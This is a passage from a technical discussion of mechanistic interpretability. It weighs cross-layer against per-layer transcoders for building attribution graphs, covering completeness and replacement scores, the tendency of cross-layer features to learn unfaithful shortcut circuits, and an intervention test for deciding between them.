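Interventions give mixed evidence on whether CLT graphs reflect how the original model works. Across pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. When the researchers changed activations in both the original model and its replacement, the effects in the two models one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised error of about 0.4, and the differences grew substantially in later layers. The graphs are therefore useful for finding hypotheses, but long chains of influence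 need separate tests.

### What features that span layers contribute

The benefits of CLTs come partly from features that span layers, and they show up clearly in the comparison with transcoders trained separately for each layer. The table gives figures for two example prompts, which Ameisen and colleagues label "capital-analogy" and "uspto-telephone". For each prompt they built one graph from 10 million cross-layer features and another from 10 million per-layer ones:

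| Measure | Example prompt | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | capital-analogy | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | uspto-telephone | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | uspto-telephone | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Completeness is the share of the inputs to important nodes that does not come from errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to errors. On the second prompt, the two graphs have nearly equal completeness but very different replacement scores. On average across a set of test prompts, moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change in method.

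Shorter paths could produce a gap like this. If each step back through a graph accounts for 80% of the influence, 64% is still accounted for after two steps but only 41% after four. CLTs may therefore do better largely because their paths have fewer steps, even if each step accounts for hardly more of the influence.

Shorter paths are an advantage if the missing steps only repeat information, but a CLT can also remove real steps. Suppose the MLP at layer 1 produces a result that the MLP at layer 2 uses to produce another. If the input at layer 1 already determines both results, one CLT feature can write both directly. Using one active feature instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty, so training encourages this shortcut even though the original model computes the second result from the first.

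*Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a LessWrong post, demonstrates this in a toy model of Boolean logic. The CLT turned multi-step circuits into sums of one-step circuits that gave the same outputs. The post also gives preliminary evidence that cross-layer and per-layer transcoders disagree in similar ways on real language models. In the Copenhagen example, per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, while the CLT graph did not. Ameisen and colleagues say that if these features do reinforce each other in the original model, the CLT is unfaithful to it.

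A higher replacement score does not necessarily mean a more faithful replacement model. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four transcoder designs and finds that the one with the worst reconstruction has the second-highest replacement score. That design uses 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for the best design, so influence has more routes through features. In the tests that Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe, further training brought the replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's, reducing the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, but lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore treats the score as a measure of reconstruction, and judges replacement by how closely the whole substitute model matches the original's predictions.

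Kamath and colleagues did not need features that span layers for their attention case studies. They used SAEs trained on one layer at a time and explained attention by tracing what earlier layers had written into a head's queries, keys and values. This supports studying several layers together, but as a sequence of linked steps. The direct evidence for cross-layer attention features in these graphs is still the modest improvement that Jermyn and colleagues reported.

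An intervention could help decide when a feature that spans layers is a fair summary. In the Copenhagen example, a researcher could suppress the Copenhagen information at a middle layer of the original model and measure what the next MLP writes. If features in layer 1 account for the whole chain, as in the CLT, that MLP should still write its usual contribution. If the contribution falls, the later step depends on the earlier one, and the graph should show both steps.
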